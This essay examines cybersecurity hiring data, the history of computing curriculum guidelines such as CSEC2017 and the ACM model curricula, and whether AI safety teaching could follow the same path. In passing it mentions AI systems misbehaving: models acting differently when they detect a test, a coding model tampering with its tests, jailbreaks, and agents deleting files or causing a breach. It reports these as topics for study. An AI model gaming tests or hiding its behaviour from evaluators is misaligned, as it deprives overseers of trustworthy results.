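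Employers usually decide whether a job requires a degree. The federal study found that 87 percent of the openings in CyberSeek asked for a bachelor's or master's degree. Few rules regulate the workers themselves. One exception is the Defense Department's directive 8140, which sets qualifications for the department's cyber staff and gives colleges a clear target.

Regulation still influences hiring. SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reported that regulation affected hiring at 95 percent of the organisations it surveyed, up from 40 percent a year earlier. SANS sells training and certificates, and the 55-point rise is probably partly due to the sample or the wording of the question. Help Net Security's *AI can't fix cybersecurity's hiring problem* (2026) lists the rules involved, including European directives and American requirements for defence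 contractors.

Job postings suggest a more modest version of the same trend. In CyberSN's data, governance, risk and compliance jobs rose from 9.4 percent of postings in 2023 to 14.8 percent in 2026. Applying those shares to the yearly totals in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (2026) gives an increase from about 25,700 compliance postings to 34,900. Over the same period, postings for the engineers and analysts who run defences fell from about 128,800 to 97,900. Much of the growth in compliance was in jobs for privacy and cybersecurity lawyers, so even when a law creates jobs, many may go to people who never took a computing degree.

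### The size of the AI safety field

A 2025 estimate puts the AI safety field at about 1,100 full-time workers worldwide, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy and other non-technical work. It adds up rough guesses of the staff at each organisation on a list. The same method gave 400 in 2022. The estimate leaves out people who split their time between safety and other AI work, so it is probably low.

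A large share of these people work at the companies that build the models. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported that Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles and company websites in March 2026 and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees between them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimate too low but declined to give their own. Anthropic said safety was part of the work of all its key teams, so a count by job title would miss many people. Most of the rest of the field works at nonprofits, universities and government institutes.

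Nobody seems to publish a count of AI safety vacancies like CyberSeek's for security, so the evidence is mainly individual employers' accounts. METR has 35 staff and offers salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said that METR could raise the money to become many times larger but could not find the people. Even if it grew tenfold, it would employ only 350 people. The shortage she describes also sounds like the one Rothke described in security, which was of rare specialists rather than beginners.

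The closest counts of job advertisements are for AI security rather than AI safety. CyberSN found about 2,400 American postings for AI security engineers in the first nine months of 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier. Rob T. Lee, head of research at SANS, reported more than 2,500 on a single day in March. The two counts almost certainly cover different sets of jobs, so neither is a reliable basis for an argument.

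CyberSeek estimates that 4.97 million people work in security worldwide, about 4,500 for each of the estimated 1,100 people in AI safety. But CyberSeek includes IT staff who have significant security duties alongside other work, while the AI safety estimate includes only people at organisations or teams known for safety. Counting only the 169,000 information security analysts in the United States in 2022 still gives about 150 for each AI safety worker worldwide. If there were five times as many AI safety workers as estimated, the ratio would be about 30 to 1.

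The estimates for 2022 and 2025 imply that the field is growing by about 40 percent a year. At that rate, it would add some 440 jobs in the next year. Even if new American computing graduates filled all of them, which is very unlikely, they would be fewer than one in 200 of the 100,000 or more who finish each year.

### Where many jobs could come from

Advocates who want to make a jobs argument therefore need to find demand for AI safety workers outside the research organisations. New laws are the obvious candidate, since the health rule created demand for security workers.

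Illinois SB 315 requires annual audits of large AI developers from 2028. Auditors need to know AI safety well to judge whether a company tested its model properly. For example, a model might behave differently when it detects a test. But there are few large AI developers. If ten of them each needed 20 auditors, the law would support 200 jobs, and experienced researchers would probably fill the senior ones.

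California's AB 1405 provides for a state registry of AI auditors. A registry alone does not require anyone to commission an audit. It would matter more to colleges if the state required registered auditors to hold a qualification, as the Defense Department does with its cyber staff.

The EU's AI Act applies to many more companies. It has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, whose providers must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. That work requires AI safety skills, but only at a handful of companies. A much larger group provides what the Act calls high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. From December 2027 at the earliest, these providers will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and monitor their products after sale. Most of that is compliance work, and a lawyer or quality manager could do much of it with help from the engineers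 who built the system.

The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. This requirement is the closest parallel to the hospital's security official, and it could affect thousands of employers. Like the American rule, though, it allows an employer to give the task to an existing employee.

Companies that use AI are hiring without waiting for these rules. Among organisations that had added security roles, 30 percent told SANS they had hired AI governance analysts, who typically write policies and track which AI systems a company uses, and 32 percent had added AI security engineers. It is less clear how far AI has changed ordinary security jobs. Cisco's research group found that the share of postings requiring AI skills had doubled in a year to 28.5 percent across the G7, while CyberSN found that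 the share of American postings mentioning AI was flat at about 15 percent. The two cover different countries and use different search terms. In any case, the skills that Cisco's group lists, such as Python and managing AI agents, have more to do with using AI than with making it safe.

One new job the Cisco group identified does call for AI safety knowledge. An AI forensics expert uses training data and records of prompts to investigate AI systems that have failed or caused harm. To find out why an AI agent deleted a customer's files, for example, the expert would ask what its developers rewarded it for during training as well as who had access to it. The group has found few postings for this job so far.

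On present evidence, hundreds or low thousands of jobs need deep knowledge of AI safety. The jobs that might number in the tens of thousands mostly need compliance or security skills. An advocate could fairly say that a course on how AI systems go wrong would help an AI governance analyst do better work, but it would be misleading to tell students that employers are waiting to hire tens of thousands of AI safety specialists.

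### Automation, and a case that does not depend on jobs

Even the small specialist market may not last, because AI companies hope to automate safety research along with other research. OpenAI announced in 2023 that it wanted to build an automated alignment researcher. A topic added to the next model curriculum in about 2033 would not reach its first full class of graduates until about 2037, and no forecast of AI safety hiring for that year is very reliable.

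The usual answer is that people will still have to check the machines' work, and that they must understand it to do so. Security gives this answer some support, since 49 percent of organisations in the SANS survey said that AI had reduced manual analysis, but only 16 percent had cut staff. However, organisations most often reduced security analyst roles, where beginners have traditionally learned the work. If AI safety follows the same pattern, employers will want experienced supervisors but new graduates will find few places to gain that experience, which would weaken the jobs argument for a degree program.

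A requirement for all computing students can be justified without showing demand for specialists. Alongside its famous forecast, Morgan's 2017 report includes the claim that every IT job is also a security job. If that is true, every computing student needs some security training, however many specialists the market can absorb. Computing already treats ethics this way. ABET expects graduates of every accredited computing program to make judgments based on legal and ethical principles, and that requirement did not depend on demand for computing ethicists. Similarly, a programmer who gives an AI agent access to a company's files has some responsibility to the people whose files they are, even if the programmer's job title doesn't mention safety.

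This argument's weakness is that teachers of many other subjects, such as accessibility, privacy and energy use, can also say that every programmer has a duty in their area, and a curriculum has limited hours. Committees value employer demand partly because it helps them choose between subjects. But demand does not guarantee that a subject will be required. In February 2025, CSAB's board declined to advance required AI coverage for computer science degrees, even though employers were asking for AI skills.

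Advocates who rely on a duty of care will need examples of ordinary companies, not only AI laboratories, causing harm by deploying AI carelessly. Lee gave one at the launch of the SANS survey: a data breach that an internal AI agent at Meta triggered on 19 March 2026. A class could study a case like that in an hour or two, and learning to limit what an agent can access would help even students who never apply for a job in AI safety.

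## Agreeing on what the subject contains

Teachers who accept that every programmer owes users some care still have to decide what to teach. Security teachers took about twenty years to agree on this, from their first annual meeting in 1997 to CSEC2017.

### Twenty years of meetings

The annual Colloquium for Information Systems Security Education brought together professors, federal officials and employers. In its first decade, the closest thing they had to a shared syllabus was the set of federal training standards that the NSA used to judge colleges. Conklin and Bishop report in *Contrasting the CSEC 2017 and the CAE Designation Requirements* that universities objected to this because the standards described training, while four-year colleges mainly offer education. For example, a training standard might require a system administrator to configure a certain kind of access control, but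 a professor would rather teach why access controls fail, since that knowledge stays useful after the product is replaced.

Smaller groups did the detailed work. Working groups at ITiCSE, an international conference on computing education, write joint reports around the time of the meeting. The 2009 group surveyed the teaching of information assurance, the government's usual name for security at the time. A group in 2010 worked on curricular guidelines, and one in 2011 looked at two-year and four-year colleges. The 2009 members included Matt Bishop of the University of California at Davis and Elizabeth Hawthorne, who both went on to write CSEC2017, and Victor Piotrowski, a program officer at NSF. NSF also supported a three-day workshop in October 2010. *Building the Cyber Security Workforce of the 21st Century* (Hoffman, 2010) describes it as a chance to reflect on the lessons of the government's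 own education programs.

Little of this reached ordinary computing teachers. NSF asked ACM's Education Board for help, according to the award record on Grantome. In its report on the project, ACM conceded that computing educators, judging by their conferences, had shown little interest in security even though employers badly wanted graduates. The board decided to gather recognised experts whose advice other teachers would respect. NSF gave it $67,260, with Piotrowski as program officer, and the experts met in Atlanta in February 2013.

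They wanted colleges to encourage interest in security at every level, described the field as multidisciplinary and fast-changing, and thought high-quality education in it belonged mainly at master's level. They did not produce a syllabus. A year later, McGettrick, Cassel and colleagues (2014) presented the findings in *Toward Curricular Guidelines for Cybersecurity* at the main American conference on computing education and invited discussion.

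The NSA was drawing up its own list for its academic centers at the same time. It held workshops around the country to write "knowledge units", each a set of topics on one theme. O'Brien (2013), who directed a security education center at a Maryland community college, pointed out that nobody from a community college had attended the Las Vegas workshop. He urged colleagues to attend the workshops in San Antonio, Atlanta or Denver, because the new list would apply to two-year colleges as well as universities.

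In July 2014, professors and members of the professional societies started the Cyber Education Project to develop guidelines for undergraduate degrees and make a case for accrediting those degrees. The accreditation work contributed to ABET's later criteria for cybersecurity, and a new joint task force took over the guidelines.

### How the task force worked

ACM's Education Board began assembling the Joint Task Force on Cybersecurity Education in August 2015, and work started the next month. ACM's partners were IEEE-CS, the security group of the Association for Information Systems, and the security education group of the International Federation for Information Processing. Bishop and Diana Burley, a professor of human and organizational learning at George Washington University, led the task force. Ten of its eleven members worked in the United States, and Lynn Futcher taught in South Africa.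 Hawthorne taught at a two-year college, so community colleges were represented this time.

The members started from the 2013 model curriculum for computer science, the requirements for the NSA's centers, the NICE Framework, and material from ISC2 and GCHQ. Their introduction cites ISC2's forecast of 1.8 million unfilled posts, a lower figure than the 3.5 million in the overview.

In June 2016 about 75 people met in Philadelphia for three days to debate what a cybersecurity degree should include and how to organise the guidelines. The task force used their answers to draft a first framework and briefed government representatives from ten Southeast Asian countries in Singapore that August. In September it surveyed people on the framework and received 231 responses from 20 countries. Respondents asked for a clearer audience, a simpler structure and room for emerging topics.

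A full draft followed in January 2017. I3P's *ACM Joint Task Force on Cybersecurity Education Releases Report* (2017) announced it on 8 February, a week before comments closed. (I3P is a security research consortium that Burley directed.) The task force took another draft to a conference in Rome in May and finished the final version in December.

When the Joint Task Force on Cybersecurity Education released its guidelines, it credited more than 325 advisers from 35 countries. About 270 of the roughly 320 people named in the appendix worked in the United States, so the advice was less international than the number of countries suggests. Some of the working groups were also very small. The same seven people drafted three of the eight subject areas (component, connection and system security), with an extra member from Intel for one of them. These three had been a single area until 2017, when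 the task force split it because it had grown too large.

### What the funders may have shaped

NSF, the NSA, Intel and the professional societies paid for the work. The federal money probably mattered most at the beginning. Without NSF's request, ACM would have had little reason to take up a subject that most computing teachers were ignoring.

It is harder to tell whether the funders influenced the content. Several features suit American government employers. Four of the seven people who drafted the three systems areas worked at US Air Force institutions. One unit covers cyberwar and deterrence, and the digital forensics topics include the Fourth and Fifth Amendments to the US Constitution. The task force also planned "roadmaps" to link courses to the job categories in the NICE Framework. But a mostly American committee might have made the same choices with private money. I3P had told NIST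 that the country needed model guidance to expand its security workforce, so the co-chairs and the government already wanted much the same thing.

Other evidence suggests independence from the NSA. Bishop had co-written a critical analysis of the agency's centers in 2009. The framework's topics include Signal and Tor, which people use to avoid surveillance, and the ethical responsibilities of professionals who take part in surveillance. The task force had also sent out the framework for comment by the end of fiscal 2016, and the NSA's award dates from fiscal 2017, so that grant, at least, cannot explain the framework.

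### The structure of CSEC2017

The Joint Task Force on Cybersecurity Education defines cybersecurity as a computing-based discipline whose purpose is "to enable assured operations in the context of adversaries". It adds that the subject includes law, policy, human factors, ethics and risk management.

The phrase "computing-based" settled an argument about which field the subject belongs to. A degree has to be based on computer science or a related field, so a law school's course on data breaches can be part of a cybersecurity degree but not its basis. The reference to adversaries separates security from ordinary reliability. For example, an attacker shutting down a server is a security failure, but a server overheating is an engineering failure. An earlier version, which the Joint Task Force on Cybersecurity Education posted on its website, mentions adversaries only at the end, after the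 list of related fields, while the final version mentions them in the first sentence. The boundary is not strict, since the guidelines also cover disaster recovery, and a backup has to work whether a flood or a criminal destroyed the original.

CSEC2017 divides the subject into eight knowledge areas:

| Knowledge area | What it deals with | Examples of what every student should learn |
|---|---|---|
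| Data security | Data in storage, in use and in transit | Basic cryptography, data erasure |
| Software security | Writing and maintaining secure programs | Least privilege, patching |
| Component security | Parts that go into larger systems | Supply chains, reverse engineering |
| Connection security | Physical and logical links between parts | Attacks on connections and transmissions |
| System security | The assembled system | Access control, recovery |
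| Human security | People's data and behaviour | Social engineering, identity management |
| Organizational security | An organisation's ability to do its work safely | Risk management, planning |
| Societal security | Effects on society as a whole | Cybercrime, privacy |

The examples in the last column come from the "essentials", the 44 concepts that every cybersecurity student should learn whatever the program's focus. The guidelines list learning outcomes for each essential, such as explaining how attackers crack passwords, but they don't set classroom hours, so a department cannot use them to tell whether an essential needs one lecture or ten.

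Six crosscutting concepts connect the areas. Three are the traditional goals of security: confidentiality (only authorised people can see the data), integrity (the data are accurate) and availability (people can get the data when they need to). The others are risk, adversarial thinking (considering what an opponent might do) and systems thinking (considering how social and technical limits affect each other). The task force added systems thinking late; the draft that Conklin and Bishop described did not include it. A teacher can use adversarial thinking to discuss both a badly protected database and a phone call from a fake help desk.

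The last part of the structure is the disciplinary lens, meaning the field in which a cybersecurity degree is based. That field may be computer science, computer engineering, information systems, information technology or software engineering, and it affects how deeply students study each topic.

### One topic followed through

Cryptography, which uses mathematics to keep messages secret and prove who sent them, is a knowledge unit within data security. Its topics include the mathematical background, ciphers with one shared key, and ciphers with a public and a private key. "Basic cryptography concepts" is one of the essentials, so every student should be able to choose a suitable tool for a situation and discuss the dangers of inventing their own method.

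The guidelines mention particular ciphers as examples but leave the choice to the teacher. Conklin and Bishop explain why using the Data Encryption Standard, which was state of the art in the 1970s and obsolete by the 2000s. A requirement to understand shared-key ciphers would still make sense after a requirement to learn that particular cipher had become outdated.

Cryptography also comes up in other areas. In system security, digital signatures let one part of a system check the identity of another. In societal security, students can debate whether manufacturers should build "back doors" into encrypted products. The emphasis also depends on the student's discipline. A computer science student might analyse why a cipher resists attack, while an information systems student might decide which of a hospital's records need encryption.

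At college level, the topic is recorded as entries in a spreadsheet. *Joint Task Force (JTF) on Cybersecurity Education* (Levy, Burley and Mattord, 2018) shows a sample program in which six of eight courses include outcomes on cryptography, but only the dedicated cryptography course covers the dangers of inventing one's own method. The spreadsheet makes it easy to spot that if this course were an elective, some students would miss something every graduate is supposed to know.

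### Comparison with the NSA's units and CyBOK

The NSA's centers also have to teach knowledge units, and professors asked which of the two sets they should support. Conklin and Bishop answered that the two serve different purposes. In 2014 the NSA replaced its old training standards with knowledge units. A college must fully cover a mandatory core and optional units that fit its program, but it decides how to teach them. Many colleges found the first version inadequate, and in 2016 NSF paid for a wiki where teachers could revise it. The revision added vocabulary lists and links to NICE job tasks and industry certificates.

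Conklin and Bishop advised designing a degree with CSEC2017 and then using the NSA's units to describe it to the NSA. They expected the two sets to converge, but only after several revisions. Teachers needed materials as well as lists, and a separate group of colleges set out to provide them. The NCAE-C Curriculum Task Force's *National Cybersecurity Curriculum Task Force* (2023) describes a free catalogue of 951 curriculum items, with lessons mapped to the various guidelines.

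Britain's Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK) is closer to a reference book. A team led by Awais Rashid at the University of Bristol published the first full version in 2019 with government funding. Specialists wrote chapters on what their fields had established, with references, and other experts reviewed them. A lecturer preparing a class on malware can learn the material from CyBOK, whereas in CSEC2017 she would find a heading and a list of topics.

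| | CSEC2017 | NSA knowledge units | CyBOK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Designing a program | Judging a program | Summarising established knowledge |
| Contents | 8 areas, 44 essentials | A mandatory core and optional units | 21 areas in the 2021 version |
| Who has to use it | Nobody | Colleges that want the NSA's designation | British universities that want government certification of a degree |

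CyBOK and CSEC2017 also arrange the subject differently. CyBOK has one chapter on privacy and online rights. CSEC2017 divides privacy among data, human, organizational and societal security, and makes it essential only in the human and societal areas. The CSEC2017 arrangement encourages many teachers to mention privacy, but each may assume a colleague has covered it properly.

### Disputes over scope

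Security educators never fully settled what belongs in the subject. The experts in Atlanta preferred master's degrees, the Cyber Education Project wanted undergraduate ones, and the Joint Task Force on Cybersecurity Education wrote for "post-secondary" education, which ranges from a single course to a whole degree. The project had called the field "cyber sciences", and the task force chose the more familiar "cybersecurity". Other educators use cybersecurity as an umbrella label for many related disciplines, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that puts computing at the center.

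Teachers also disagreed about whether students should learn to break into systems. The task force wrote that studying attacks is often a good way to learn defence, but it left penetration testing courses optional.

Most of these compromises gave departments more freedom. This made it easier for four societies to endorse CSEC2017, but it also lets very different degrees claim to follow it. A department with a strong law faculty and one with a strong hardware laboratory can both use it without changing much. Making a subject compulsory requires something firmer, such as the list of essentials.

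### The same template for AI safety

AI safety has plenty of teaching material but no agreed list of topics. Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) covers the safety of individual AI systems, safety engineering, complex systems, machine ethics, collective action problems and governance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, groups risks by how harm arises: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic effects such as changes in the job market. Boaz Barak's graduate course at Harvard in the fall of 2025 was closer to the daily work of AI companies. It covered jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), written specifications of how a model should behave, reward hacking, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

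These sources overlap enough to support a draft that follows the task force's pattern. The table below is one possible version, and no professional body has endorsed it.

| Possible knowledge area | Mostly settled | Disputed | Likely to change within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and training | Developers often reward something slightly different from what they want, and models exploit the difference | Whether better feedback will solve this for much more capable systems | Training methods |
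| Behaviour in new situations | Models can fail on inputs unlike their training data | How likely a model is to behave well in training and pursue other aims later | Which jailbreaks work |
| Testing | A test can reveal a danger but cannot prove that none exists | What a good result means if the model can recognise a test | Benchmarks and scores |
| Interpretability and monitoring | Watching what a model does catches some failures | How far to trust explanations of its internal workings | Tools |
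| Human control | Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage it can do | Whether people can supervise systems that outperform them | Which tasks companies leave to agents |
| Misuse | Criminals use AI for fraud and for help with hacking | How much AI adds to the danger of biological weapons | Model capabilities and safeguards |
| Safety in organisations | Incident reports and independent checks help to prevent accidents in other industries | Whether methods from aviation suit AI | Company safety policies |
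| Society and law | Competition can push developers to take risks | Whether jobs, fairness and concentrated power belong in the subject | Laws and agreements |

Of the task force's crosscutting concepts, risk, adversarial thinking and systems thinking carry over easily to AI safety, although the adversary may be the AI system itself. Confidentiality, integrity and availability are less useful, because a chatbot that flatters a user into a bad decision may leave all the data secret, accurate and available. AI safety would need at least two concepts of its own. One is optimisation pressure, because training a system hard to raise a score makes the score a worse guide to what the developers wanted. The other is uncertainty, because people have to make decisions about risks that nobody can yet estimate well.

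Reward hacking fits this structure about as well as cryptography fits CSEC2017. In the first area, students learn why the coding model tampers with its tests. They learn to check whether it edited the test files under testing, and to remove its permission to edit them under human control. The organizational area covers who reads the resulting report and has the authority to delay a release. A software engineering student might write the permission rules, while an information systems student might decide what a company should ask a supplier before buying the model.

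Agreeing on a definition would be much harder. The word "adversaries" gave security a rough boundary, but "serious harm" defines AI safety less clearly. Some teachers would include a lending model that discriminates, while others would reserve the name for disasters or for systems that escape human control. Even a single group of experts can change what it includes quickly. The 2025 edition of the international report had separate sections on privacy, copyright and the environment among its systemic risks. The 2026 edition dropped those sections, kept the one on jobs and added one on human autonomy. A committee that had copied the 2025 headings would have needed to revise them within about a year.

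The settled column of the table is short, and much of it comes from older fields such as software testing and safety engineering. It would be enough for a few lectures for every computing student, but not yet for a whole degree.

### Who could write the guidelines

No professional society appears to have a task force on the teaching of AI safety. ACM's "Living Curriculum" task force comes closest, but it covers all of computer science. The Computing Research Association, which represents university departments and research laboratories, runs an NSF-funded project, LEVEL UP AI, to reach agreement on what undergraduate AI education should contain. AAAI helped write CS2023 and would be a natural partner for ACM. Somebody needs to explain what "Ethics and responsible AI" should include in CSAB's draft criteria for AI degrees, and a respected committee could do that by publishing guidelines. Nonprofits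 such as BlueDot Impact already run AI safety courses and can change them whenever they like, but computing departments have no particular reason to follow a nonprofit's syllabus.

Security was in a similar position in 2012. Teachers had held meetings for years, but the main societies had not taken up the subject. NSF got ACM to act with a grant worth less than a seventh of the current maximum for CyberAICorps's Innovation Track. The obstacle for AI safety is therefore more likely to be finding a society willing to apply for a grant than finding the money. An NSF program officer went looking for such a society for security, but no official seems to be doing that for AI safety.

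### Starting now or waiting

An early start would give AI safety a better chance of being included in the next computer science volume, due in about 2033. A little over five years passed between the start of ACM's grant and the final version of CSEC2017. At that pace, a society that applied to NSF by the April 2027 target date would finish in the second half of 2032 at the earliest. The volume's committees will probably start drafting around 2030, so they would have to work from an unfinished document. Any delay would leave them with a less complete one, and a subject that missed the 2033 volume might wait another decade.

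Meanwhile, teachers and accreditors will have to decide for themselves what "responsible AI" means. Once departments have built courses around a narrow reading, they will have little reason to add alignment. CSEC2017 also suggests an answer to the objection that AI changes too fast. The task force left the choice of ciphers to teachers, and a committee on AI safety could, without naming any benchmark, require students to understand why a test may miss a danger.

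The first argument for waiting is that few people could help write the guidelines. By 2017 the NSA had been designating colleges for more than fifteen years, and hundreds of departments could comment on a draft from experience. AI safety has perhaps 1,100 full-time workers worldwide, only some of whom teach, so a panel of 325 advisers would take up almost a third of the field. Many of the best-qualified people work for a few AI companies, whose interests would affect the result at least as much as the NSA's or Intel's could have affected CSEC2017. A committee might play down risks that embarrass those companies, or define the subject so broadly that any ethics course would satisfy the guidelines.

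A poor list could also last a long time. The task force recommended a review of CSEC2017 within five years, and some of what experts now write about AI will be out of date within a year. Security teachers could leave disputes open because they already shared confidentiality, integrity and availability as goals. AI safety has no equivalent goals that all its teachers accept, and a committee that tried to choose them by vote in 2027 might drive away those who lost.

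These objections are strongest against guidelines for whole degrees, which few employers are asking for anyway. They are weaker against a list of perhaps ten essentials for all computing students, drawn from what is already settled. An ITiCSE working group could draft the list for little more than the cost of attending the conference, as one did for security in 2010. The group would need members who work on alignment, AI security and fairness, because these groups disagree about the scope. If they could not agree on ten essentials, there would be little point in asking a society to convene 325 advisers.

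## Getting core hours in the model computer science curriculum

Every computing student will be taught a list of essentials only if departments make time for it, and that time is usually measured in core hours in the model curriculum. Security gained core hours gradually, starting with a few scattered through the 2001 edition.

### Three hours in 2001, fourteen in 2008

The 2001 edition divided computer science into 14 knowledge areas, none of which was security. The University of Cambridge's *Computer Science Curricula 2001*, which lists the units on operating systems and networking, shows three core hours on network security. Cryptography was optional, and so was "security and protection" in operating systems, so a department could follow the core exactly without explaining how a computer keeps one user out of another's files.

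The next edition, ACM and IEEE Computer Society's *Computer Science Curriculum 2008* (2008), was an interim update by a task force of ten. They emailed more than 8,000 people and got about 163 comments from 68 people through a website. Security came up repeatedly, and industrialists sent what the task force called "urgent requests" to make it compulsory for every computing graduate.

The task force thought that people associated security too narrowly with passwords, firewalls and encryption, when many breaches begin with an ordinary programming mistake. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program sets aside room for 20 characters, accepts 200, and writes the rest over neighbouring memory. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully can make the computer run his own instructions. The new edition therefore put security into the teaching of programming as well as into systems courses:

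- four hours on the foundations of security, within programming;
- two hours on secure programming, in which students repair a small flawed program and explain whether a buffer overflow is possible in the language they know best;
- two hours within operating systems;
- six hours within networking.

Security then had 14 of the 290 core hours, or 4.8 percent. Some of those hours came from other topics in the 2001 core. Operating systems kept its 18 hours, but memory management fell from five to three, which made room for two on security. Networking kept its 15 hours, but its security unit grew from three to six and a three-hour unit on the web became optional. The six security hours in programming did not have to be offset hour for hour, because the core as a whole grew.

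The task force considered creating a knowledge area for security but decided against it. Its members remembered the "intensive argument, debate and even tension" over core hours in 2001, and thought it dangerous to change the allocation without repeating that exercise. The new security unit shows signs of haste. Its published learning objectives include an instruction that the drafters evidently left for themselves: "Add a very simple risk-assessment learning outcome here".

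### An area of its own in 2013

Work on the next full edition began in 2010 with a survey of about 3,500 department chairs and directors of undergraduate studies. ACM and IEEE Computer Society's *Computer Science Curricula 2013* (2013) reports that 201 people replied, fewer than 6 percent, and that more than half of them were at research universities. When asked what the curriculum lacked, respondents indicated "a strong need" for security and for parallel and distributed computing. Reviewers had asked for the same two subjects in 2008, so the steering committee made each a knowledge area.

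Teachers with government support could influence the details. The committee presented its drafts at the 2011 meeting of the heads of the NSA's designated centers and at the security educators' annual colloquium. It also took advice from a security workshop sponsored by Intel and NSF, and from ACM's NSF-funded project on cybersecurity guidelines. But security was already on the list of new areas before any of those meetings, because department chairs had asked for it.

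The committee wanted to add subjects without requiring more teaching time than the 2008 edition did, and it found that many strong departments already left out at least an hour of the old core. It therefore split the core into two tiers. Every student had to cover all of Tier 1, while a department could omit up to a fifth of Tier 2. The full core came to a little over 300 hours, but a department that taught 90 percent of Tier 2 would need no more time than under the 2008 edition.

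Security received nine hours of its own. The committee explained in the finished chapter, ACM's *PS*, that security was unique among the areas because its topics were "pervasive throughout other Knowledge Areas", and listed the related topics elsewhere in the curriculum. The first draft, *Information Assurance and Security*, had counted eight hours for security itself, only two of them in Tier 1, and 69 hours of related topics in other areas. Those 69 hours would be nearly a quarter of the whole core, so the count must have included much general material that helps with security, such as careful programming.

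### Fewer hours in 2023

When work began on CS2023, security had already become a computing discipline with its own guidelines. According to ACM's *SEC* (2022), an early draft, the committee for the area adapted these guidelines for computer scientists and separated concepts that needed emphasis in the security area from those that belonged in other subjects. ACM explains that the final chapter has the simpler name "Security" because the field had been "rebranded as Cybersecurity" since 2013.

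The hours fell. The table in *Body of Knowledge* gives security six core hours, a third fewer than in 2013.

| Edition | Security's own area | Security within other areas | Whole core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | None | 3 hours, in networking | Under 290 hours |
| 2008 | None | 14 hours, in programming, operating systems and networking | 290 hours |
| 2013 | 9 hours | 69 hours in the first draft, on a much wider count | A little over 300 hours |
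| 2023 | 6 hours | Hours from all 16 other areas | 270 hours |

Security's share of the core fell from about 3 percent in 2013 to 2.2 percent in 2023. The whole core shrank too, but only by about a tenth. ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI's *Executive Summary* (2024) describes the new core as "kept to a minimum".

Two other changes make the loss less serious than it looks. In 2013 a department could leave out some of the nine hours, since most of them were probably in Tier 2, but CS2023 has only one tier and requires all six hours of every department. CS2023 also introduced "KA core" hours for departments that choose to teach an area in depth. Security has 35 of them, so a department that chose it would teach 41 hours, or about one full course.

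The committee still meant every student to study security outside those six hours. ACM describes security as "a crucial component of the skillset of any CS graduate". The contents list of *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI, 2024) includes a unit on secure processors under computer architecture and one on data security and privacy under data management. Comparing the total hours for such units with the 69 hours in the 2013 draft would be misleading, because the committees counted differently. The drop from nine hours to six is clear, but it is uncertain whether students following the whole curriculum would now be taught more about security or less.

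### One area or many

Departments can teach a knowledge area's topics in any course, and the CS2013 committee discouraged them from treating each area as a course. Whether a subject gets its own area or is spread through the other chapters therefore mostly affects who writes the recommendations and how easy they are to find. It also affects teaching, because a department that sees a chapter called "Security" may well create a course with the same name.

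The argument for spreading the topics across courses is that a system is secure only if its main parts are, a point the 2008 task force applied to programming, databases, networks and user interfaces. A student who learns to check the length of an input while learning to read input may do it from habit. If she first hears of the problem in a senior elective, she has already written programs for three years without checking. Spreading the topics also adds less class time, since an hour on safe input can replace an hour on input.

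The main risk of spreading a topic across other areas is that nobody is responsible for the whole, as can happen with privacy in CSEC2017. A new teacher may also drop an hour that has no obvious purpose in the course. The 2008 task force considered a separate area so that someone would look at security "in a systematic and disciplined manner". The CS2013 committee gave a similar reason for the area on parallel computing. It could have put parallel algorithms with algorithms and multicore chips with architecture, but it preferred to set out the essentials in one place. A separate area also gets its own committee at the next revision, and that committee can defend the hours.

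A department can teach security both as its own area and within other areas. ACM CCECC, the ACM committee for two-year colleges, drafted a curriculum in which security has its own area and an appendix lists the security-related learning outcomes in every area. A department chair can use such a list to check whether each outcome is taught in some course.

Good classroom evidence on either approach is scarce. The committees argued from the nature of the subject and from experience. The course examples in CS2013 show what departments do but don't compare what their students learn. A fair test would give the same flawed code to students from both kinds of department, a year after their last security lesson, and count the flaws each group found.

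Changing existing courses is hard under either approach. SIGCSE, ACM's group for computing teachers, held a session on this at its 2025 conference. SIGCSE's *The CS2023 Security Challenge* (2025) describes the aim of the new chapter as making security "unavoidable" in a degree, but its organisers conceded that such changes are "sometimes easier to propose than implement". Few departments require a security course.

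### Parallel computing as a test case

Parallel and distributed computing became a knowledge area in the same edition as security, so comparing the two can suggest which pressures mattered. Parallel and distributed computing received more core hours than security in 2013, and it still has more in CS2023, with nine hours to security's six.

The argument for teaching parallel computing began in the 2000s, when chipmakers started to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. A program that performs its steps one after another uses only one core, so it gains little from a computer with eight. The 2008 task force concluded that software would have to do several things at once to exploit the new chips, and that this was a lasting change. As with security, the task force considered creating a new area but spread the topics across existing ones instead. By my count of its units, the 2008 curriculum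 already had 15 core hours on the subject: six on concurrency in operating systems, six on multiprocessing in architecture and three on distributed algorithms.

Parallel computing also had organised supporters. IEEE's technical committee on parallel processing ran an NSF-backed curriculum initiative, and the initiative's committee advised on CS2013. CS2013 lists two people from Intel and one from NVIDIA among its individual contributors. Both companies sell chips that need parallel programs, although the list does not record what each person commented on.

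Government alarm and unfilled jobs seem to have played little part in getting concurrency its core hours. The 2008 task force justified concurrency by the change in chips, without citing a threat to the country or a count of unfilled jobs for parallel programmers. It did mention a general shortage of computing graduates, but as a reason to attract more students to the whole field. NSF money helped both security and concurrency, so comparing them cannot show whether a subject could succeed without public funding. The comparison does show that a subject could get core hours without a forecast of unfilled jobs.

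A subject can have its own area in the curriculum without getting core hours, and it can later lose the area. Computational science, the use of computers to model physical and other systems, had an area in 2001 and 2008 but no core hours. The societies had concluded from their surveys that teachers did not agree that every computer science student needed it. It kept an area in CS2013, but CS2023 has no area of that name.

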